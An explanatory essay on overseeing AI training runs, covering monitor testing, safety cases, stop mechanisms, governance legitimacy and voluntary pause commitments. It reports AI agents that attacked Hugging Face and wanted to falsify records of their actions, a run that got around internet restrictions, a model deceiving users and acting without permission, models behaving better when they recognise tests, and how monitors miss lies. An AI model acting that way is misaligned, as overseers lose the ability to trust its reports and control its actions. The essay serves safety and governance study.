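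METR's reconstruction of the attack's timeline shows how testing a method on cases with known answers can overstate its accuracy. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to check a clock. To test the estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and tried to recover them. The typical error was 12 seconds. But known times tend to cluster, so most of the test cases were easy, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, half of which were not in the original test.

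Planted faults can be too easy in the same way, so designers should model them on real incidents as closely as they can and keep some unused for later tests. Otherwise the overseer may become good at recognising test cases but still miss real faults.

People can also read a random sample of what the overseer read, which works well for common errors. METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched its transcripts for the actions that had produced them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts had small parts missing, though, so they contained only a bit over 90% of that activity. Random samples are much worse at finding rare misses. If an overseer has missed 10 harmful transcripts among roughly a million, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of containing any of them. For a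 95% chance, people would have to read about a quarter of the million. They will learn more about false alarms by reading flagged transcripts, and more about misses by concentrating on transcripts the overseer found slightly suspicious but did not flag.

Using overseers from different companies should make their misses less correlated. Their models still learn from much of the same public text, so the developer needs to measure the correlation rather than assume it is zero. Sending transcripts to a rival's model also gives away some of the developer's secrets. The developer could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines. That model may be less capable, but a weaker overseer with different blind spots can still be a better second reader than another copy of the first.

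The last precaution is to hide the chain of thought from graders during training, since training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. OpenAI tries to do this, but it accidentally exposed the chain of thought to graders in some of the training for its recent models. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

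The Hugging Face transcripts suggest the precaution is worthwhile. Many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions, but METR found no evidence that they planned to manipulate their chains of thought, where they discussed their cheating quite openly. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI avoids training on the reasoning, though it isn't sure. If that is the explanation, a developer that finds a bad plan in a model's reasoning should fix the grader or environment that encouraged it rather than penalize the reasoning.

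## Safety cases: the evidence required before training continues

When an AI overseer finds no misbehaviour, the model may have behaved well or the overseer may have missed something. Someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for training to continue. In other dangerous industries, developers support such decisions with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it.

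### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has four parts:

- **The claim** is what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million per year.
- **The argument** breaks the claim into smaller claims and explains why they add up to the large one.
- **The evidence** supports each of the smaller claims.
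- **The conditions** are the limits within which the argument holds. In the same example, the developer needs a new case once further training has used more than 10% of the computing power that pre-training took.

Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

Suppose a monitor flagged none of 10,000 transcripts. A checklist would record only that the monitor was switched on. A test report would give the result and the method, and a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model, would list the result among many others. In a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why no flags means no misbehaviour, perhaps by showing that the monitor catches misbehaviour planted by staff. The developer would then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

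A safety case also differs from a company-wide policy such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. In a safety case, the developer must justify the policy's thresholds as well as follow the policy.

### From reactors to training runs

Feakins, Habli and Morgan report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Most other industries relied on fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave companies too little reason to look for dangers themselves. Britain began to require safety cases from railway companies in 1994, and parts of the aviation industry use them too. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

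Early proposals for AI safety cases mostly concerned the decision to release a model. That made sense while the main danger came from what customers might do with it, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were research models that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes failures that pre-deployment tests missed and staff discovered while using a model internally.

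In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered some of that evidence from smaller runs. Reviewing evidence during training can also help staff find and correct a faulty grader before the model has spent weeks learning from it.

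### OpenAI's guidelines and reviews

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover only reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

Much of the evidence would concern alignment. Staff would review the data and the graders, study earlier runs, run worst-case tests on the model and track how often it recognises that it is in a test. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to set thresholds for such recognition and block a run that crosses them. Containment is another safeguard in case alignment fails. OpenAI also recommends write-once storage for transcripts and live monitoring that can page someone on call and pause a run automatically.

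thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, outlines the rest. Before a run, staff would hold a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that it has gone badly and work out why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the run, and staff would need to be able to return the model to an earlier state. After an incident, they would look for the root cause, examine how they had detected the problem and publish what they learned. thezvi would also count a misaligned attempt as an incident if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This seems right, since a developer that counts only successful attempts learns more about its safeguards than about its model.

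On 18 November, OpenAI explained that as a model moves from research to internal and then external deployment, safety reviews consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. During research, when the model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Alignment matters more once the model has wider access. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. Management can overrule it, subject to oversight by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

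A run also needs an approved safety case to continue. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI requires one for every research job that uses agents. Each job has an identification number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, OpenAI's system checks that it still has permission. The system rejects the request if staff or a monitor have ordered a stop, and it rejects all requests if the control room fails.

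Deciding to stop a run takes longer than stopping it. Under rules announced in August, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone met these targets. In September, a run that had got around OpenAI's internet restrictions continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run failed to stop automatically, which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped. The control room should fix the failure to stop automatically, though CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent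 test results for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is halfway through a reinforcement learning run that trains an agent to repair faulty programs and report whether the repairs worked. The developer claims that the run has not rewarded deception. The agent deceives the developer if it reports that a repair worked when it knows the repair failed.

Many reinforcement learning methods strengthen whatever the model did in attempts that scored above the average for the same task. For example, an agent might attempt an impossible repair four times, admitting failure three times and scoring 0 each time, then lying once and scoring 0.8. The average is 0.2, so the lie is 0.6 above it and the honest reports are 0.2 below it, and training makes the agent more likely to lie and less likely to admit failure.

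Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is a useful model for breaking the claim down. thezvi lists four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not encourage subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about detectability supports the other three, because finding no subversion is reassuring only if Apollo could have found it.

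A case about deception could have a similar structure:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The record contains every attempt and score that the model learned from | Hashes lodged with an outsider; an auditor recomputes some of the training | Someone altered a part that the auditor didn't check |
| The graders don't reward false reports | An auditor changes honest reports of failure into claims of success and has the graders score them again | The agent tells a kind of lie that the auditor didn't try |
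| Deceptive attempts did not score above average | An AI overseer compares every report with the log of what the agent did; people check a sample | The overseer missed some lies |
| The overseer would recognise deception | The share of planted lies that it catches; code showing that graders never saw the chain of thought | Real lies are harder to spot than planted ones |
| The latest checkpoint is no more deceptive than the first | The developer and outsiders test a series of checkpoints | The model recognises the tests |

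The case would lapse if staff changed a grader, added a new kind of task or trained for longer than the case allowed. It would also lapse after any incident that contradicted one of the smaller claims.

The argument is weakest where it depends on the overseer recognising deception, because the overseer's misses are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, an overseer that catches only 10% of lies would have about a 0.003% chance (0.9¹⁰⁰) of missing every one of 100 lies. But a model that discovers a lie which scores well will tend to repeat it, and an overseer that misses the lie once will probably miss it every time. Training also weeds out the lies that the graders catch, so the surviving lies have each got past at least one AI judge. If the overseer and the grader are copies of the same model, those lies will probably get past the overseer too.

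The developer can strengthen this part of the case by using a different model as the overseer. It can also ask people outside the team to invent lies that get past the graders, then check whether the overseer catches them. Even if the overseer does, the developer has good evidence only that the run did not reward the kinds of deception somebody thought to try. The developer should claim only this and let the reviewers decide whether it is enough.

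### Objections and replies

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the independent adviser had failed to check their work properly. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that only rubber-stamp a decision.

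AI companies face similar pressures. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he thinks moving so quickly from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its practices.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Someone arguing that a system is safe may well stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers making a proper safety case gather evidence about risks throughout development. Buhl and colleagues add that writing the argument down makes it easier for other people to find gaps in it. That helps only if those people have time to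 read it and a reason to look for gaps.

Some AI researchers therefore want reviewers to read a "risk case" as well, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. A pre-mortem serves part of the same purpose, but only if staff feel able to speak freely. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme until the company dismissed her and two colleagues. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. According to Financial Express, OpenAI says it encourages critical debate.

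Another problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share a of the tests and never deceives anyone in those. If it deceives in a share m of all the tests, the rate when it doesn't suspect a test is

d = m / (1 − a).

Suppose a model never deceives when it recognises a test. If tests show deception 1% of the time and the model recognises half of them, the real rate is 2%. If it recognises 95% of them, the real rate is 20%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. This supports OpenAI's proposed threshold for test recognition, but developers usually estimate the recognition rate from the model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The safety case should therefore rely more on the training record and on monitored internal use, where the model is doing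 real work.

Nobody can currently put a reliable number on the total risk either. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of one is less than one in ten million per year. Engineers in other industries can often estimate total risk by combining the measured failure rates of separate parts, but a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates. In 2024, Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, though it still hoped a safety case could set an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe.

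Rough numbers can still help reviewers decide what to work on. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the claim about the overseer is false, and a 5% chance for each of the other four claims in the example. The chance that at least one claim is false could be as high as 50%, the sum of the five chances. A perfect record would lower that maximum only to 45%, while halving the doubt about the overseer would lower it to 35%.

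Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases without enough of the method. One published example presents evidence and concludes that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. Researchers also tend to justify a release on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers test their engines too, but an engine counts as safe largely because of careful decisions during its design. If AI developers leave out this part of the method, the method's use in other industries is no reason to expect it to work for AI.

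This is a good criticism of many existing AI safety cases, but it doesn't show that a better one is impossible. OpenAI's guidelines address part of it by requiring evidence about decisions made during training, but they leave out pre-training and deployment, and Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting a system's life into separate cases. A bad habit a model picks up from its pre-training data may become dangerous only when it gets new tools months later, and two teams writing separate cases could each leave the problem to the other.

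### Who can reject a safety case

From 1994, British train companies needed Railtrack to approve their safety cases. Railtrack owned the track and earned much of its income from those companies. After a crash at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people in 1999, the government gave the job of approving safety cases to the Health and Safety Executive, a public regulator.

A safety case can control whether training continues only if someone who doesn't benefit from the run can see all the evidence and refuse permission to continue. That refusal must stand until the developer produces better evidence, whatever its managers want.

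OpenAI's research lead has an interest in the run going ahead. The head of safety has less of one, but still works for management. thezvi would like many people at different levels to have a veto, including the board and technical staff. Apollo can criticise OpenAI's evidence but can't stop a run.

People inside OpenAI can sometimes win an argument for caution. The company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and took actions without permission. But Sam Altman described this as a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users, so the cancellation probably also served the company's commercial interests. That makes it weaker evidence about what would happen if a safety reviewer wanted to stop a promising and expensive training run.

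The Safety and Security Committee comes closest to having the necessary independence. To decide whether training continues, it would need to receive the safety case for every major run, with enough time and expert help to question it, and management would have to accept its refusal. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which owns shares in the company, so even its members are less independent than a public regulator. In Britain, a nuclear operator can't start up a new reactor until the regulator gives permission.

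## What makes AI governance legitimate

An authority is legitimate if it has the right to decide, which is different from having the power to enforce its decisions. Britain's nuclear operators can hardly dispute their regulator's right to refuse permission, because Parliament gave it that right. If METR told OpenAI to stop a training run, OpenAI could reply that nobody had given METR the right to stop it, even if METR was correct about the danger.

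Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to make rules and penalize those who break them. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe that it has this right. People might mistakenly trust a regulator that the industry secretly controls, or reject one that deserves their support.

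Legitimacy also differs from legality, effectiveness and popularity. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. It cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order may well have been legal, but outsiders who didn't know the department's reasons couldn't judge whether it had used its power properly. A company might prevent a disaster by sabotaging a rival's dangerous training run, but it would have no right to sabotage it. A court can legitimately make a ruling that most of the public opposes.

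### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two ways to justify a government's power. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say in decisions, and output legitimacy comes from decisions that serve people well. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from making decisions through a process that is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

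If a government limits the size of training runs, the limit's input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected had a say, usually through their representatives. Its throughput legitimacy depends on whether officials published their evidence, listened to objections and allowed appeals. Its output legitimacy depends on whether it made AI safer without unreasonable burdens. Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, but corrupt or biased procedures damage trust whatever the results.

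Results in AI safety are unusually hard to judge. If a regulator delays a model and no disaster follows, the delay may have prevented a catastrophe or merely held back a harmless product. An AI authority therefore can't justify itself mainly by its results, and its legitimacy depends more on who gave it power and how it uses that power.

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which no world electorate chooses. *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (Karlsson Schaffer, 2010) summarises their standard as requiring that such a body have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, and let people find out enough to judge it. The standard is a compromise between requiring only the consent of governments, which would count a dictator's consent as his people's, and requiring international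 bodies to be as democratic as states, which would disqualify all of them.

This compromise is hard to apply to AI. A worldwide limit on frontier training would probably fail without China, but China's consent doesn't count as democratic consent under this standard. A deal between only the United States and China might work, but the United States would be the only democracy that had agreed to a rule affecting everybody.

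### Four kinds of authority

The main candidates for deciding whether AI training continues compare roughly like this:

| Authority | Who has a say | Procedure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own safety body | Directors or trustees | Mostly private | Some delayed releases at OpenAI |
| Evaluators chosen by the company | The company and the evaluators | Partly public, with redactions | Useful findings, but no power to stop a run |
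| An elected government, by informal accord | Voters, indirectly | No vote by the legislature | Too early to tell |
| A regulator under statute | Voters, through the legislature | Usually published rules, reasons and appeals | Depends on its staff, money and powers |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more public backing than most company committees. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in 2025, the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits, when making safety and security decisions. The committee can require the company to halt a release, and Kolter, its chair, testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee asked for delays.

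The committee's independence is weaker than these powers suggest. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who didn't also sit on the company's board, and the company had until late October to name another. Two recently appointed directors run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. OpenAI also hasn't published what counts as a "safety and security" decision, and the committee can't convincingly claim the right to make decisions if outsiders don't know which ones it may make.

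Under the terms Anthropic announced in 2023, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. This gives them influence over who runs Anthropic, but not a direct veto over a training run. The trustees also choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust may restrain managers who care too much about profit, but the public has no say in it.

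Outside evaluators get their role from a contract, so they can report a danger but can't order anyone to stop. An elected president backed the White House Accord, but it was voluntary and Congress never voted on it.

A regulator created by statute has the best claim to legitimacy because it can have a democratic mandate, though the statute may not give it much power. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, permanent. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but couldn't block their release. Amodei, by contrast, wants the federal government to have the power to block models that fail independent safety tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*.

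### What the public wants

AI companies say the public should help decide the pace of AI development. OpenAI, quoted in Business Today, says the decision whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slower development would leave more time for public deliberation.

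Surveys suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The result is more convincing because the question stated this tradeoff, but it didn't specify a particular limit or mention the risk of falling behind China. Support in a poll also doesn't give anyone the right to impose a slowdown.

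In a citizens' assembly, people chosen at random hear from experts and discuss a question before making recommendations. Ireland held one in 2016 and 2017 that recommended relaxing its abortion law, and 66% of voters backed the change in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-person climate assembly without filtering them, but the government dropped or weakened many, and the members rated the government's response poorly. Assemblies probably add more legitimacy when a government says in advance what it will do with their advice and then does it.

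In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for an AI model. Anthropic trained a model on the results, but the company also chose the question. It asked how a model should behave and did not ask how fast to build the next one.

Any national process leaves out most of the people at risk. In an assembly of 100 people chosen at random from the world, about four would be American and 17 Chinese. The other 79 or so would come from countries that build few or none of the most capable models.

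### An elected government that declines to slow development

In September 2026, Donald Trump rejected calls to slow AI development. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Voters elected Trump, and no AI company or evaluator has a better claim to set national policy. A legitimate government can make a bad decision without losing its right to decide, so people who think he is wrong should try to persuade him, Congress and the voters.

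The procedure was weaker. Trump responded on social media and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A refusal after public hearings, with published reasons, would be more legitimate, even with the same outcome.

Whether a government may legitimately allow AI development to continue also depends on the size of the risk. If continued development had a one in a million chance of killing a large share of humanity, few people would say that allowing it violated anyone's basic rights. If the chance were 10%, many would say that no election could authorise it, especially since most of the possible victims had no vote. People who disagree about whether the government may refuse to act therefore often disagree about how great the danger is.

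Trump's refusal also didn't forbid any company to slow down. Each developer could still do so alone, though it would risk falling behind.

### Public protection or a cartel

Developers could avoid falling behind by agreeing to slow down together. On 12 September, Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They say the companies made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of paid subscriptions.

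CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' central claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption from competition law. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs want publicly accountable governments to set binding safety rules, and that they haven't yet proved their allegations.

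Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are usually illegal per se, which means the court won't consider any justification. If a court treated a joint pause as a limit on output, the companies couldn't defend it by showing that AI was dangerous.

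Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic if the danger were catastrophic and fell mostly on people who weren't customers. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

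He compares different versions of a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The risk of breaking competition law depends on the design:

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Low | Rivals may continue |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test can restrict the others |
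| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High | A court may call it a cartel |
| A statute requires the pause | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

A pause is more likely to hold if the companies make firm commitments, check one another's compliance and punish cheating, but those features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. The public statements of 12 September contained little of this, so although they show that the executives liked Amodei's plan, they are weak evidence that the companies agreed to delay anything.

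One way to recognise a cartel is to ask whether its members would gain from the agreement even if there were no danger. Promising to run certain safety tests would mostly cost them money, while promising to release models less often could let them sell existing models for longer and spend less on new ones. But the more suspicious promise may also be the more useful one, since in Gan's model a common rule on speed lowered the chance of catastrophe far more than extra computing power for safety did.

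Officials have mostly resisted an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also reports that Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department, the other federal competition authority, invited the companies to discuss specific concerns. The department's existing cybersecurity policy lets rivals share technical warnings about attacks. A similar policy for AI could cover dangerous faults in models, but extending it to release dates would be harder.

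For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that if safety could justify less competition, companies would soon cite other social goals too. Guidance would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

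Critics of the companies doubt their motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would stifle new companies. The concern is fair, but a leading company would benefit from a slowdown whether or not the danger was real, so its support is little evidence either way. A government could reduce the advantage to established companies by limiting only the most capable models and deciding itself when to end the limits.

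The companies and the people suing them agree on a good deal. OpenAI said in its June paper that no company should decide the pace of AI, which is close to the plaintiffs' position. They disagree about what companies may do together while the government declines to act. Even if an agreement prevented a catastrophe, a few executives would still be deciding for everyone else. The companies would have a better claim to be acting for the public if they published the terms, let outsiders decide when a pause began and ended, and gave way to any law Congress passed.

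### Experts who act without a mandate

Experts sometimes act before any government does. In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments in genetic engineering. They had no authority to order this, but scientists largely complied. A conference at Asilomar in California drew up safety guidelines the next year, and in 1976 the US government issued its own for research it funded.

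The pause was effective and probably did little harm. But Berg's group claimed only to be giving advice, governments soon took over, and the scientists had less money at stake than AI developers have now. Even so, critics objected that scientists had settled a question about public safety largely among themselves.

An AI evaluator could publish a warning and ask developers to stop without anyone's permission, but it would need a mandate to punish a developer that refused. If a group of experts gained control of the data centres and could halt any training run, developers could not appeal its decisions, even if its judgement were excellent, and the public could not replace its members if they became careless or corrupt. An emergency might justify a brief intervention if the group then handed the decision to a court or government.

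### Does legitimacy change behaviour?

So far legitimacy has been a moral question, but it may also have practical value. If developers recognise an authority's right to decide, they may obey it even when they could get away with cheating. Skipping a check then pays only if

G > p × F + L,

where G is again the gain from skipping, p × F the expected penalty, and L the cost that a company places on defying an authority it recognises. L might include staff resigning or customers leaving, as well as managers' consciences. In the earlier game with two developers, an expected penalty of 20 fell 5 short of deterring a developer whose rival also skipped, so an L of more than 5 would be enough. With weak audits and weak law, L would have to be more than 20.

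There is good evidence that legitimacy affects how individuals behave. In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed people in Chicago and found that those who considered the police and courts legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. People may not report their own behaviour accurately, but experiments have found similar effects. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had students play a game in which each player did better by refusing to cooperate. The players voted on whether to fine anyone who took advantage of a cooperative partner, but a computer sometimes ignored the vote and decided for them. The same fine produced more cooperation when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it.

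Companies are less well studied. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that Australian nursing homes complied better after inspections when their managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But nursing home managers don't expect to lose an enormous market by falling a few months behind. It is still an assumption that L would be large enough to matter to a frontier developer. The lack of resistance to OpenAI's safety committee supports the idea only slightly, because nobody outside the company knows how costly the delays were.

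It is even less certain that rivals would accept limits more readily from a legitimate authority. Alberto reports that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. The response fits the theory, since an American executive was a poor choice to set a limit for China. But if China believed that slowing down would harm its interests too much, it might have rejected the same limit from the United Nations.

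### Whether legitimate procedure is too slow

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, AI could handle tasks 64 times as long by the end of a two-year legislative process, so a rule written for the models at the start could easily be out of date.

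Legislators can avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance who has authority and leaving the technical details to a regulator. OpenAI's control room can already carry out a stop order quickly, and a statute could settle who may give one. For example, it could let a regulator immediately pause a training run for 30 days, require the regulator to give its reasons within a week, and let the developer appeal to a court. The regulator could act quickly because the democratic process of granting its powers would already be complete.

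Deadlines can also help, but their effect depends largely on what happens when officials miss them. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI didn't finish the evaluation in time, so an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through. If developers had to wait for the evaluation instead, understaffing would delay safe models. Making developers wait seems better for models that could cause irreversible harm, and it would give companies eager to release their models a strong reason to lobby for more inspectors.

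Public participation can take months rather than years. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on riskier genetic experiments, then set up a board of nonspecialist residents. The board heard from scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research continue with additional safeguards, which the council soon made law. The process took a little over six months. At the current pace, the length of tasks AI can handle would roughly triple in that time. A similar board could still give useful advice on AI if developers held back their riskiest training runs while it worked.

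## Whether voluntary promises hold under competition

Developers can promise to hold back a risky training run before any law requires it, and several have made such promises. Such a promise is a credible commitment if, when it applies, breaking it would leave the developer worse off than keeping it. Outsiders learn very little from a promise to run a test that the developer wanted to run anyway, because the developer gives up nothing by keeping it.

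In the two-developer game, a developer gains 13 by skipping its checks if its rival runs them, and 25 if its rival skips too. Suppose developer A publicly promises to run its checks, and breaking the promise would reduce its payoff by 20 because customers and staff would leave. A will keep its promise if developer B checks and break it if B skips.

A could promise to run its checks regardless of what B does, or let the promise lapse if B skips first. The conditional promise may restrain B better. If A is certain to check, B earns 63 by skipping and 50 by checking. If A will copy B, B earns 35 by skipping and 50 by checking, so B checks. For this to work, A has to see what B did before making its own choice. Without audits, A could wrongly conclude that B had skipped its checks, or pretend to think so.

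### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to what a model could do. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company had to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards, as Firstpost explains.

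The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, including programs that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. The same month, it narrowed ASL-3's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version.

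Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Some models came close to the policy's thresholds, but Anthropic couldn't establish whether they had crossed them. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
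- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards that one company can't provide.** The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible, and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

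The argument is reasonable, but any developer can make it about its competitors. Anthropic also accepts that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It kept the promise while the burden was, by its own account, reasonable, and withdrew it before the more demanding levels applied. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have paused if it had kept the pledge. Dropping the pledge openly was more honest than quietly breaking it later, but a promise is not a credible commitment if a company can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep.

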